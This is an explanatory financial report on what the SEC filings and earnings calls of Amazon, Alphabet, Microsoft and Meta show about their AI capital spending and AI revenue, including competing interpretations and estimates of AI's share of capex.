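# What company filings show about AI spending and AI revenue at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

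## What the reports contain and where AI sits in them

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) are among the biggest builders of the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence. Together they spent about $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and their executives attribute most of it to AI. Because their shares are listed in the United States, all four must file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Outsiders have to start from those accounts to work out how much the companies spend on AI and how much they earn from it.

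### Four kinds of document

A company's results reach the public in four documents, and the amount of checking behind them differs a good deal.

The annual report, Form 10-K, is the most thoroughly checked of the filings. It contains a full set of accounts with explanatory notes, a description of the business, a list of risks and management's commentary on the year. An outside auditor examines the accounts and notes, and the chief executive and finance chief certify the report in writing. For Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche tested samples of the evidence behind the figures and concluded that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. Deloitte also described the two areas that required the most difficult judgement, neither of which concerns AI: the timing of revenue from contracts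 that bundle several products, and a long dispute with the US tax authority. Because the auditor's opinion covers only the accounts and notes, whatever a company writes about its AI strategy in the front half of a 10-K is management's own unaudited account.

After each of the other three quarters, the company files a Form 10-Q, a shorter report with unaudited accounts. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June, Alphabet asks readers to use the report together with its 10-K for 2025. Officers still sign a 10-Q, and it usually contains more than the press release issued around the same time. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reviewed Alphabet's 10-Q dated October 28 and found a good deal that the release had left out, including $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started.

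Microsoft's financial year ends in June and the other three companies' in December, so in late 2026 the newest audited figures from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta cover 2025. Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion that year, and it plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

The earnings release is a press release with the main tables and selected highlights. The company files it with the SEC as an attachment to a short form. Microsoft (2026), for example, attached its April release to a filing signed by its chief accounting officer. The release has no audit opinion, and the company chooses the order in which it presents its results. Amazon (2026) opened its October release with its highest operating margin ever and the fastest growth of its cloud business in nearly five years. Further down, it reported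 that its capital spending had exceeded its cash from operations by $42.4 billion over twelve months.

Most of the statements about AI come from earnings calls, on which executives read prepared remarks and take questions from analysts. On its July 2026 call, Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant it sells to businesses, and said that roughly two thirds of its capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The call opened with a warning that predictions might prove wrong and that Microsoft accepted no duty to update them. A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with such warnings. The general law against securities fraud still applies to a call, so an executive who invented a seat count would be in serious legal trouble. But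 no accounting standard defines a "paid seat" or an "AI data centre", and a company can stop reporting such numbers from one quarter to the next.

### The parts of the accounts that matter for AI

A segment is a part of a company whose revenue and operating profit the company reports separately. Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, before interest, tax and gains on investments. Amazon's three segments are North America, International, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, 23% of the company's total, and AWS operating profit of $17.8 billion, 63% of the total. The segment table does not break these figures down further and has no row for AI.

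The cash-flow statement records money coming in and going out. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet took in $84.9 billion from its operations and paid out $80.6 billion in a row named "purchases of property and equipment", about double the $39.6 billion of a year earlier. That row includes both new offices and racks of AI chips. It is the usual starting point for capital expenditure, or capex, meaning money spent on assets that last for years, though companies define the term slightly differently. Cash from operations minus capital expenditure gives free cash flow, which was $4.3 billion for the half-year. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the third quarter, after capital expenditure of $51.4 billion.

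Cash-flow statements in these filings usually cover the financial year to date, so readers must subtract the previous year-to-date total to get a single quarter's figure. Poleg uses this method in *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* to chart the spending of the four companies and Oracle.

The property note breaks down a company's property and equipment by type. Microsoft's had cost $431.8 billion as of the end of June 2026. Servers, network equipment and software made up $215.9 billion of this, up from $132.8 billion a year earlier, and buildings and improvements made up $182.7 billion. The note separates machines from buildings, but it doesn't separate servers that run AI models from servers that do other work, such as storing email.

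A company spreads the cost of a new server over its useful life, the number of years it expects to keep the server in service. The part charged against profit each year is called depreciation. A $6,000 server takes $1,000 a year off profit if the company expects it to last six years and $1,200 if it expects five. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to the year's expenses, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. When spending rises fast, depreciation lags well behind it. Microsoft paid $115.9 billion for property and equipment in the year to June 2026 and charged $34.3 billion of depreciation.

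The lease note covers what companies rent. An operating lease works like ordinary rent. A finance lease is closer to buying on credit, and the tenant records the asset as part of its own property and equipment. In June 2026 Microsoft owed $66.6 billion on finance leases and $21.9 billion on operating leases. It had also signed $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet started. That is about eight times its debt excluding leases. Some of these leases still had conditions to meet, and the landlords had not handed over the sites, so the amount appears in the note but not on the balance sheet.

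The last part covers remaining performance obligation, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Alphabet calls it revenue backlog. If a customer signs up for $300 million of cloud services spread evenly over three years, then after the first year $100 million has become revenue and $200 million remains in the backlog. Microsoft had $684 billion outstanding in June 2026, about twice its revenue for the year, and expected to earn roughly 30% of it within twelve months. The note does not divide the total between AI and other services.

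### Where AI falls in each company

Amazon's AI business is mostly in AWS, which sells access to AI models through its Bedrock service and rents out the chips to run them. AWS also includes an older and very large business in storage, databases and ordinary computing. Amazon reported in October that the largest US companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year before, without giving either amount. The $220 billion capital spending plan covers even more, including robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio.

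Alphabet has AI in both of its main businesses. The smaller, Google Cloud, had revenue of $30.7 billion and operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists both the developer platform Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise, an AI product for businesses, in this segment, along with cybersecurity and office software. The larger, Google Services, had revenue of $96.3 billion, most of it from search advertising. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI features with bringing people back to Search more often, so some advertising revenue is presumably a return on AI too. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because advertisers pay for clicks and not for AI summaries.

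Alphabet records some of the cost outside both segments. It has centralised part of its AI research, including work on its most advanced models, in a group that supports all its businesses. Google Cloud's operating profit therefore does not reflect the full cost of developing the models that Google Cloud sells.

Microsoft has AI products in all three of its segments. Microsoft 365 Copilot is in Productivity and Business Processes, with Office and LinkedIn. Azure, the cloud platform on which customers rent computing power and AI models, is in Intelligent Cloud. The consumer version of Copilot is in More Personal Computing, where Microsoft groups it with the Bing search engine under search advertising.

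The costs are harder to follow than the products. Microsoft charges most costs directly to the segment that causes them, but it shares out certain operating expenses, chiefly those for AI infrastructure and training and for marketing, generally in proportion to gross margin (revenue less the direct cost of providing the product). On the figures for the year to June 2026, that rule would assign about $51 of every $100 shared to Productivity and Business Processes, $35 to Intelligent Cloud and $14 to More Personal Computing, whichever segment's products had used the computers. Intelligent Cloud's profit is therefore partly a result of this formula, which limits its use as a guide to the profit on AI. Readers cannot reverse the allocation, because Microsoft does not divide its assets among segments and calls it impracticable to identify how much depreciation each segment's profit includes.

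Meta earns its money from advertising and has no cloud segment comparable to those of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, so it uses AI largely to improve its existing business, as Axios' *We still don't know how, or if, AI makes money* points out. If the investment works, Meta's advertisements become better targeted and people spend more time on its apps. The gain then appears in the accounts as advertising revenue, which might have grown anyway.

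None of the four companies reports the sales or profit of its AI data centres separately, and no accounting rule requires them to. Axios looked for hints in the profit margins of the cloud units, but those units also include very profitable businesses unrelated to AI. The closest figure to AI revenue in Microsoft's audited notes is for one customer, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft holds a stake of roughly a quarter in OpenAI, so the accounting rules on related parties require it to disclose the revenue it records from OpenAI, which was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. That figure covers neither Microsoft's other AI customers nor the cost of serving OpenAI.

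### How a total can be exact and the AI part unknown

Suppose a company named Larkfield has a cloud segment and an advertising segment. In its 10-Q, it reports spending $10 billion on property and equipment during the quarter and breaks that total down by type of asset, which it isn't required to do. Larkfield could be either of the two companies below (amounts in billions of dollars).

| Type of asset | Reported spending | AI part, first case | AI part, second case |
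|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Buildings | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Other | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

AI accounts for 80% of the spending in the first case and 30% in the second, but Larkfield files the same accurate 10-Q in both. This is because the accounts classify spending by what the company buys, not by whether it uses it for AI. Larkfield itself may not know the exact split. The same machines might rank advertisements in the morning and run a cloud customer's AI model in the afternoon, and Microsoft told analysts in July that its customers increasingly build on AI and non-AI infrastructure together. AI revenue is also unclear. If the cloud segment reports sales of $12 billion, the AI part could be $2 billion or $7 billion.

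Larkfield's finance chief might then say on the earnings call that most of the quarter's spending was for AI. This would rule out the second case, but the amount could still be anywhere between $5 billion and $10 billion, and it would depend on what the finance chief counts as AI. Amazon's October release leaves readers with much the same uncertainty. Amazon reported that its purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, had risen by $94.8 billion over twelve months, and that the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". If "primarily" means more than half, at least $47 billion of the increase was for AI. The statement does not give AI's share of the spending that Amazon was already doing a year earlier.

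## Three views of how much the reports reveal

Executives at the four companies, and many of the analysts who follow their shares, think the reports give investors what they need. Sceptics think the reports leave out the most important figure, the return on AI spending. A smaller group treats the missing AI figures as a measurement problem and tries to estimate them by reading several companies' filings together.

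### The executives' case

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave the fullest version in his April 2026 letter to shareholders. He took up the public debate over whether AI is over-hyped, whether there is a bubble and whether the returns will be attractive, and answered "no, no, and yes".

"We're not investing approximately $200 billion in capex in 2026 on a hunch," he wrote. He said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity AWS planned to buy that year, and much of it would start earning money in 2027 and 2028. The only commitment he named was OpenAI's, worth over $100 billion. He also said AWS was selling new capacity as fast as it could install it and still could not meet demand. Two large customers had asked to buy all of the year's capacity on Graviton, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. Because Graviton is not specialized for AI, their requests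 are better evidence of a shortage of computing power in general than of a shortage of AI capacity.

The rest of Jassy's argument is about timing. Amazon pays for land, buildings, power and chips between six and 24 months before it can bill anyone for using them. The buildings then last 30 years or more and the chips five or six. While spending grows faster than revenue, free cash flow falls, even if every project eventually pays off. Jassy recalled that AWS went through the same cycle in its first period of rapid growth, and said he liked the results. He is right about the mechanics, but if good and bad investments look alike in the cash-flow statement for the first couple of years, nobody can tell from today's accounts whether his plan will work.

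On the July 2026 call, Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein asked Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, how the company would protect itself if the industry ended up with more data centres and chips than it needed. Hood replied that most of the money goes on processors, which have fairly short delivery times, so if demand changes, "you just slow down what is, in fact, the largest component". Land and buildings cost less, and Microsoft can delay construction or fill a building with machines in stages. Its customers are spread over many countries and industries, and its own products also use the capacity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year a railway-building boom ended in a financial panic, and that Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad".

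Charles Fitzgerald, who has reviewed the companies' capital spending every year for a decade, describes an earlier slowdown at Microsoft in the *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on his site Platformonomics. In late 2024 the company slowed construction, dropped leases for gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that spending growth would ease, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. Slowing down is therefore possible, but it does nothing about processors already installed and little about contracts already signed. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

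Analysts who share the executives' confidence tend to look at the whole company rather than its AI business. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan's analysts considered the industry's profitability intact and expected its cash from operations to pass $900 billion by 2027. They also expected capital spending of more than $1.1 trillion in 2027, so by their figures the companies will need outside money. JPMorgan thinks the companies are choosing to borrow while conditions are good.

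Another view is that a separate AI line would mislead. Officials at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have told investors that customers who take up AI also buy more storage, databases and ordinary computing (S&P Global, 2026). If so, AI sales alone would understate what the investment earns, and total cloud revenue might be a better measure. Disclosure of cloud revenue has improved. In October, Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time, reporting $33.2 billion, up 48% (Bishop, 2026). But this view is hard to test, because only the companies can see how much of the ordinary business AI brought in, and they have not published a figure.

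The case is weakest for Meta, which has no cloud contracts to cite. In October, Meta's management said that its Muse AI was very expensive to run. They expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year, after which it would be profitable once its revenue was large enough. Investors who accept this are relying on forecasts of costs and revenue that do not appear in the accounts.

Investors seem to want more information than the reports give them. Jassy's April letter included a figure for AWS's AI revenue, and Amazon's shares rose more than 5% that day. SiliconANGLE suggested the new figure as one possible reason in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026). If that is right, the reports had left out information investors needed.

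### The sceptics' case

Executives at all the cloud companies say that demand exceeds supply, and nobody has produced good evidence against this. Hood repeated the claim in October (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But excess demand only means that customers would buy more at today's prices, which may not cover the companies' costs.

Axios's main complaint in August 2026 was that, nearly four years into the AI boom, earnings reports had yet to confirm that the spending would produce big profits. In the second quarter, AWS's operating margin had risen by about 6.5 percentage points to 39%, and Google Cloud's had risen from 20.7% to 35.6%. But executives at both companies played down how long such margins would last. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, told Axios that the margins on AI were "meaningfully less than traditional cloud".

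A cloud segment can have a high margin even if its AI business has a poor one, because the segment's margin is an average. Suppose the cloud segment of Larkfield, the invented company, has sales of $12 billion, including $4 billion from AI, and operating profit of $4.2 billion, a margin of 35%. If the ordinary cloud business earns 40%, it contributes $3.2 billion of the profit, which leaves $1 billion for AI, a margin of 25%. If the ordinary business earns 50%, it contributes $4 billion, which leaves $0.2 billion for AI, a margin of 5%. Larkfield would report only the segment's total sales and operating profit.

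Axios found one hopeful sign in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, whose margin had stayed at about 41% despite the cost of AI. This might mean that profits will jump when the investment slows, but it is weak evidence because of the formula Microsoft uses to divide AI costs among its segments.

Stephen Bersey, head of US technology research at the bank HSBC, estimated that around half of the cloud companies' AI-related backlog came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Both were private companies when he wrote, which in his view left "significant uncertainty in assessing customer concentration risk". This matters for Jassy's argument because a commitment is worth only what the customer can eventually pay, and Jassy's example was OpenAI.

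Jason Helfstein of the investment bank Oppenheimer raised a risk that Hood's answer doesn't cover. If the world built too much capacity, the price of computing would fall, and the chips Microsoft already owned would earn less even if it stopped ordering more. These analysts are not predicting a crash. Axios found that analysts in general were not particularly worried about the lack of near-term profit, and grew nervous mainly when the companies also planned to keep building very quickly.

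Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, goes much further. After the July results, he attacked news outlets in *The AI Demand Bubble* for reporting that the AI bets of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were paying off when none of the three had broken out its AI revenue. He argues that the cloud businesses sell many things besides AI and have raised prices, so their growth alone is weak evidence that the bets are paying off. He cites analysts' estimates that most of their AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money and pay their bills with funds from investors, including Amazon and Google. He concludes that much of the growth in cloud revenue reflects investors' willingness to keep funding two companies, and is a poor guide to how much other businesses will pay for AI. Zitron is "not confident" that the three would have much of an AI business without those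 two.

He also objects that the companies stop publishing figures when it suits them. In April, Microsoft gave a run rate for its AI business, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, but in July it gave none. Earlier, it had stopped disclosing how many percentage points AI added to Azure's growth, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted in October 2025. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, also on Where's Your Ed At, Zitron attributed the lack of proper figures to poor returns. Poor returns are a possible motive, but a company with excellent AI margins would also have reason to hide them from rivals and from customers negotiating prices.

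Some of Zitron's arithmetic exaggerates the gap. In a post on Where's Your Ed At after the April results, he put Amazon's AI revenue at roughly 0.419% of its AI capital expenditure, but he divided a single month's revenue by several years of spending. A full year's revenue at the same rate would be about 5% of that spending, which is still low.

His position has a more basic tension. His best evidence is estimates by analysts at Barclays, UBS and Wells Fargo of how much of each company's AI revenue comes from the two developers. Those estimates deserve little trust if the filings hide AI revenue as thoroughly as he believes, so relying on them implies that outsiders can learn quite a lot.

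### The estimators' case

Estimators think no single report is enough to answer the question, but that combining several narrows the range of possible answers. The most systematic work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and from Fitzgerald.

Analysts must first put the companies' spending totals on the same basis. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* explains that each company defines capital expenditure in its own way on earnings calls. Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes repayments on its finance leases. Alphabet counts only cash purchases, as does Oracle, a software and cloud company that Epoch AI adds to the other four.

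Epoch AI therefore calculates spending itself instead of using the companies' own totals. It adds cash purchases of property and equipment to new finance leases, using the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their SEC filings. Where a tag is missing, it estimates the figure. For Meta, for example, it infers new leases from changes in the total value of leased assets. By this measure, the five companies' spending grew by about 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI leaves out operating leases, and it states that AI's exact share of the spending cannot be found in this data.

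To get closer to that share, estimators also use the accounts of the companies that sell the chips. Fitzgerald tried this on Platformonomics in February 2024. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, discloses in its filings the share of its revenue from its biggest customers, but doesn't name them. One customer accounted for 19% of revenue in the year to January 2024. Fitzgerald assumed it was Microsoft, which would mean Microsoft spent $11.58 billion with Nvidia that year.

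Fitzgerald could compare that with an estimate he had made a few weeks earlier from Microsoft's accounts alone. For years Microsoft's capital expenditure had been 13% to 14% of its revenue. In 2023 it jumped by about four percentage points, which suggested around $9 billion of extra spending because of AI. The two figures are fairly close, though they don't measure quite the same thing, since some of the Nvidia chips may have replaced other purchases. Both are well below Microsoft's total capital expenditure for the year. The customer's identity is an assumption. For another comparison, Fitzgerald had to estimate the companies' data-centre spending, and he called that estimate "a guess".

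Epoch AI has since extended the approach to estimate how many AI chips each large company owns. Nvidia has said repeatedly that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia had estimated how that half was split among the companies, mostly for 2024. Epoch AI starts from their estimates, checks them against each buyer's capital expenditure and adjusts them until they fit.

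The analysts' estimates gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta's spending was rising sharply. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and adjusted Meta's share up to about 13%. When it worked downwards from total capital expenditure instead, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, against 13% and 21% in its main estimate. These differences of two or three points are small enough for the estimates to be useful. But the Meta adjustment assumes that AI was driving the growth in Meta's spending, which is part of what an outsider would like to find out. The method also works less well for Amazon and Google, which design many of their own AI chips.

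Returns are harder to estimate than purchases. Epoch AI compared the five companies' cash from operations, which was growing by about 23% a year, with their cash capital expenditure, which was growing by about 70%. It projected that their combined capital expenditure would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, though not until 2027 at Alphabet and Meta. Fitzgerald, however, found negative free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in that quarter, although one-off items, including a European fine, had lowered Alphabet's. Epoch AI had warned that its projections were simple extrapolations and that it had not modelled whether AI investment would bring in more cash later, which is the return the sceptics are asking about.

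### What they agree on and where they part

Jassy, Zitron and Fitzgerald do not dispute the reported totals. Amazon's guidance, Zitron's newsletter and Fitzgerald's tables all put its planned 2026 spending at about $220 billion, up from the $200 billion planned at the start of the year. Jassy judges such spending by the contracts behind it and the revenue he expects in 2027 and 2028. Zitron compares it with Barclays' estimate of Amazon's 2026 AI revenue and finds the spending about seven times as large. Fitzgerald would first subtract spending on warehouses and satellites. He thinks the most common mistake in reading Amazon's figures is attributing all of its capital expenditure to AWS, which would have added almost $40 billion to the AWS figure for 2025.

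Zitron makes that mistake in his ratio, and he also compares assets that will last for years with a single year's sales. Jassy accounts for timing better in his comparison, but he relies on contracts he mostly doesn't name.

The disagreements come down to these:

1. How much of the capital expenditure is for AI. Executives answer with phrases such as "the vast majority", and Zitron treats nearly all of it as AI spending. Epoch AI could show from Microsoft's property note that computer equipment made up 57% of the growth in its physical assets in late 2025, but not how much of that equipment was for AI.
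2. Whether capital expenditure is the right measure of what the companies have committed to spend. Hood announced in July that Microsoft would spread the cost of its buildings over 25 years instead of 15. One effect is to turn more of its future data-centre leases into operating leases, which it doesn't count as capital expenditure.
3. What weight to give the AI revenue figures that companies publish, when they choose the definition and can stop at any time.
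4. How well outsiders can estimate the revenue that the companies don't publish. Even the banks that Zitron cites disagree with one another.
5. Who the customers are. Hood told analysts that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from outside the frontier model companies, her term for developers of the most advanced AI. Zitron replies that this revenue includes Office subscriptions and part of LinkedIn. He believes OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the AI capacity, whereas Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI at all. Some of the dispute is over which total to divide by.
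6. Whether AI revenue covers the cost. Jassy says that returns become attractive a couple of years after new capacity enters service, so on his account it is too early to judge the spending of 2026. Helfstein's worry is that prices may have fallen by then.
7. Whether the companies should have to publish more. Zitron accuses them of misleading investors by withholding AI revenue and the names of their largest customers. Leaving out a separate AI line is not in itself a breach of the accounting rules, however.

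## How much of the reported capital expenditure is for AI

In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies' capital expenditure totaled $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. They define capital expenditure differently, but the choice of definition changes the total by only a few percent. The AI share is much less certain. For Amazon, management's statements are compatible with an AI share anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

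### The totals and what they count

Microsoft's figure for the quarter comes from its finance chief, Amy Hood, in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The other three come from Fitzgerald, who also collects each company's guidance, or forecast of its own spending. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | What the figure includes | Guidance for 2026 |
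|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | Purchases plus finance leases | About 220, cash only |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | Cash purchases | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | Equipment received, whether or not paid for, plus new finance leases | About 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | Cash purchases plus repayments on finance leases | 135 to 145 |

A company can calculate its capital expenditure in several accurate ways. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, pays $10 billion for equipment, sells old machines for $0.5 billion and starts a finance lease on a $1 billion building. Its capital expenditure is $9.5 billion if it subtracts the sale, $10 billion if it counts only payments and $11 billion if it adds the lease to those payments.

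Amazon calculates its free cash flow from purchases net of proceeds from sales and incentives. 鲍 (2026) gives $75.9 billion for the quarter, which appears to be this net figure, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Fitzgerald adds finance leases and gets $78.7 billion. The gap was similar a year earlier, when CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) put the quarter at $34.2 billion and Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about $36.1 billion.

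Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease on the day the lease starts, although it will pay over many years. Finance leases made up $7.4 billion of its $45.2 billion of capital expenditure. The remainder was $37.8 billion, but Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, presumably because some of the payments were for goods that had arrived earlier. A year earlier, Microsoft (2025) reported capital expenditure of $34.9 billion, including $11.1 billion of finance leases. The remainder was $23.8 billion, but cash payments were only $19.4 billion, partly because Microsoft had not yet paid for some of the equipment it had received.

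Using cash payments for Amazon and Microsoft lowers the four-company total by 4%, from $210.2 billion to about $201.6 billion. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of the spending is for AI. The choice of measure matters more for growth rates. Microsoft's spending rose by 30% over the year on its own definition but roughly doubled on a cash basis.

Counting leases when they start also makes the quarterly figure uneven. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the third quarter, as Bishop noted, but fell short. Hood said this was because other companies were late in delivering capacity, and she lowered the 2026 forecast from about $175 billion to about $170 billion for the same reason.

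Together the companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance, Alphabet would have to spend a record $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, and Meta a record $49 billion to $59 billion.

Amazon's guidance of $220 billion for 2026, by contrast, implies that its spending will fall to about $47 billion in the fourth quarter, from $75.9 billion in the third. Amazon spent $210.7 billion on a net basis in the twelve months to September, which is its $168.3 billion of cash from operations plus the $42.4 billion by which spending exceeded it. About $38 billion of that was spent in the last quarter of 2025, since Amazon spent $128 billion that year and $89.9 billion in the first nine months. That leaves about $173 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Amazon may have brought some purchases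 forward, or it may exceed its guidance.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

### How much of Amazon's spending goes to AWS

Amazon's capital expenditure also covers warehouses and satellites, so any estimate of its AI spending has to start with the part that goes to AWS. In its guidance, the company says only that AWS gets most of the capital expenditure.

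Fitzgerald's two figures for AWS's capital expenditure in the third quarter are inconsistent. He puts it at $51.1 billion and at over 73% of Amazon's total, but $51.1 billion is 65% of the $78.7 billion total. It would exceed 73% only if the total were below $70 billion.

No published total is that low. The net cash figure of $75.9 billion gives AWS a 67% share. The total could also be the sum of the three Amazon segments' additions to property and equipment, which opencapital.sh's *Property, plant, and equipment additions* lists by quarter. In 2025, those additions came to $140 billion, more than the $128 billion of net cash spending. If they also exceeded net cash spending in 2026, using them would lower AWS's share.

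The $51.1 billion figure is more likely to be the mistake. AWS's additions were $28.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Fitzgerald reports that AWS's spending grew by 102% over the year. That growth would bring it to about $57 billion, which rounds to his 73% of the $78.7 billion total. The $51.1 billion figure fits neither his growth rate nor his percentage. This is an inference from his other numbers, and he may have measured the earlier quarter on a different basis. It is safest to treat $51.1 billion and $57.5 billion (73% of the total) as low and high figures for AWS.

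Both figures depend partly on how Amazon allocates shared assets. Its shopping business and AWS share servers, networks and data centres. According to Amazon's *Segment Information*, the company divides these assets among its segments by usage, with most going to AWS. A server that Amazon bought for AWS can therefore count partly as North American retail spending if the shopping site uses it.

AWS's share of the segments' additions also varies considerably from quarter to quarter. By opencapital.sh's figures, it was 54% in the second quarter of 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026, so one quarter's percentage is a poor guide to the year.

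### A low and a high estimate for Amazon

Andy Jassy made the most useful statement about AI's share of this money in February, when Amazon's plan for 2026 was still $200 billion. CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy* (2026) reports that he said the spending was predominantly in AWS and that "most of it is in AI." Some was for "core" workloads, his term for ordinary cloud computing, because these were growing faster than Amazon had expected.

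A low estimate is that $25.6 billion, or 32%, of Amazon's capital expenditure was for AI. This is about half of $51.1 billion, the figure used here for AWS's spending. The estimate assumes that by "most" Jassy meant barely more than half, and only of AWS's spending, although he may have meant the whole company's. It also assumes that his February remark about the year holds for the third quarter, and that nothing Amazon bought for its other businesses was for AI.

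The high estimate counts all $57.5 billion for AWS as AI spending, which gives an AI share of 73%. Jassy's statements show that this overstates the AI part of AWS. The estimate also leaves out AI equipment for Amazon's shopping business, but it assumes that this equipment cost no more than AWS's non-AI equipment, so the overstatement at least offsets the omission. Counting warehouse robots as AI would give a higher share.

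The low estimate is probably much too low. It implies that AWS spent $25.5 billion on ordinary cloud computing in the third quarter of 2026, but in the second quarter of 2024 AWS added only $12.8 billion of property and equipment for all purposes, including AI. Assuming ordinary spending in the 2026 quarter was no more than $12.8 billion, AI took at least $38.3 billion (49% of Amazon's total) if AWS spent $51.1 billion, or at least $44.7 billion (57%) if it spent $57.5 billion.

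This assumption is open to doubt. Jassy said in February that AWS was adding significant core capacity every day, mostly on its own Graviton processors, and the price of some components has risen since 2024. But ordinary spending would have to double to bring the AI share down to the low estimate. The best guess for Amazon's AI share seems to be somewhat more than half.

Amazon's October release supports a weaker minimum. Amazon attributes at least $47 billion of the year's growth in purchases to AI, and that amount is 22% of its total purchases in the twelve months to September. The true share must be higher, because Amazon was already spending on AI a year earlier.

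Jassy said on the October call that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, D'Innocenzio reported. At that pace it would have installed about 568,000 chips in the quarter. The low estimate then works out to about $45,000 per chip and the high estimate to about $101,000, including each chip's share of the server, network, building and power equipment. Both amounts are believable for expensive chips, so the installation rate does not rule out either estimate. To narrow the range, an outsider would need to know how many were Nvidia chips and how many were Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, which probably costs Amazon less.

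### What the other three companies disclose

Microsoft's split between short-lived assets and long-lived ones, which are mainly buildings, has changed quickly. The table combines figures from three earnings calls, in billions of dollars. The amounts for each type of asset are approximate because Hood gives the shares only as rough fractions.

| Call | Capital expenditure | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
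|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 34.9 | Roughly half | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| July 2026 | 41.0 | Roughly two thirds | 27.3 | 13.7 |
| October 2026 | 45.2 | Roughly three quarters | 33.9 | 11.3 |

The short-lived share is not the same as the AI share, because it includes some non-AI spending and leaves out some AI spending. It covers central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, as well as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computation for training and running AI models. In October 2025, Hood said that it also covered the replacement of worn-out servers and networking equipment. It leaves out the buildings that Microsoft builds to house GPUs.

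The rise in the short-lived share from half to three quarters is not all due to AI either. Long-lived spending fell by about $6 billion over the year, partly because more of Microsoft's data-centre leases have counted as operating leases since July. If long-lived spending had stayed at $17.5 billion, the short-lived share in October 2026 would have been about 66%.

Alphabet publishes a similar split. The vast majority of its $51.4 billion in capital expenditure for the quarter went on technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI. About 65% of the infrastructure spending was on servers and networking equipment, and 35% was on data centres, so Alphabet spent no more than $33.4 billion on servers and networking equipment. The phrase "to support" is loose, because it could apply to a data centre that also runs Search and YouTube.

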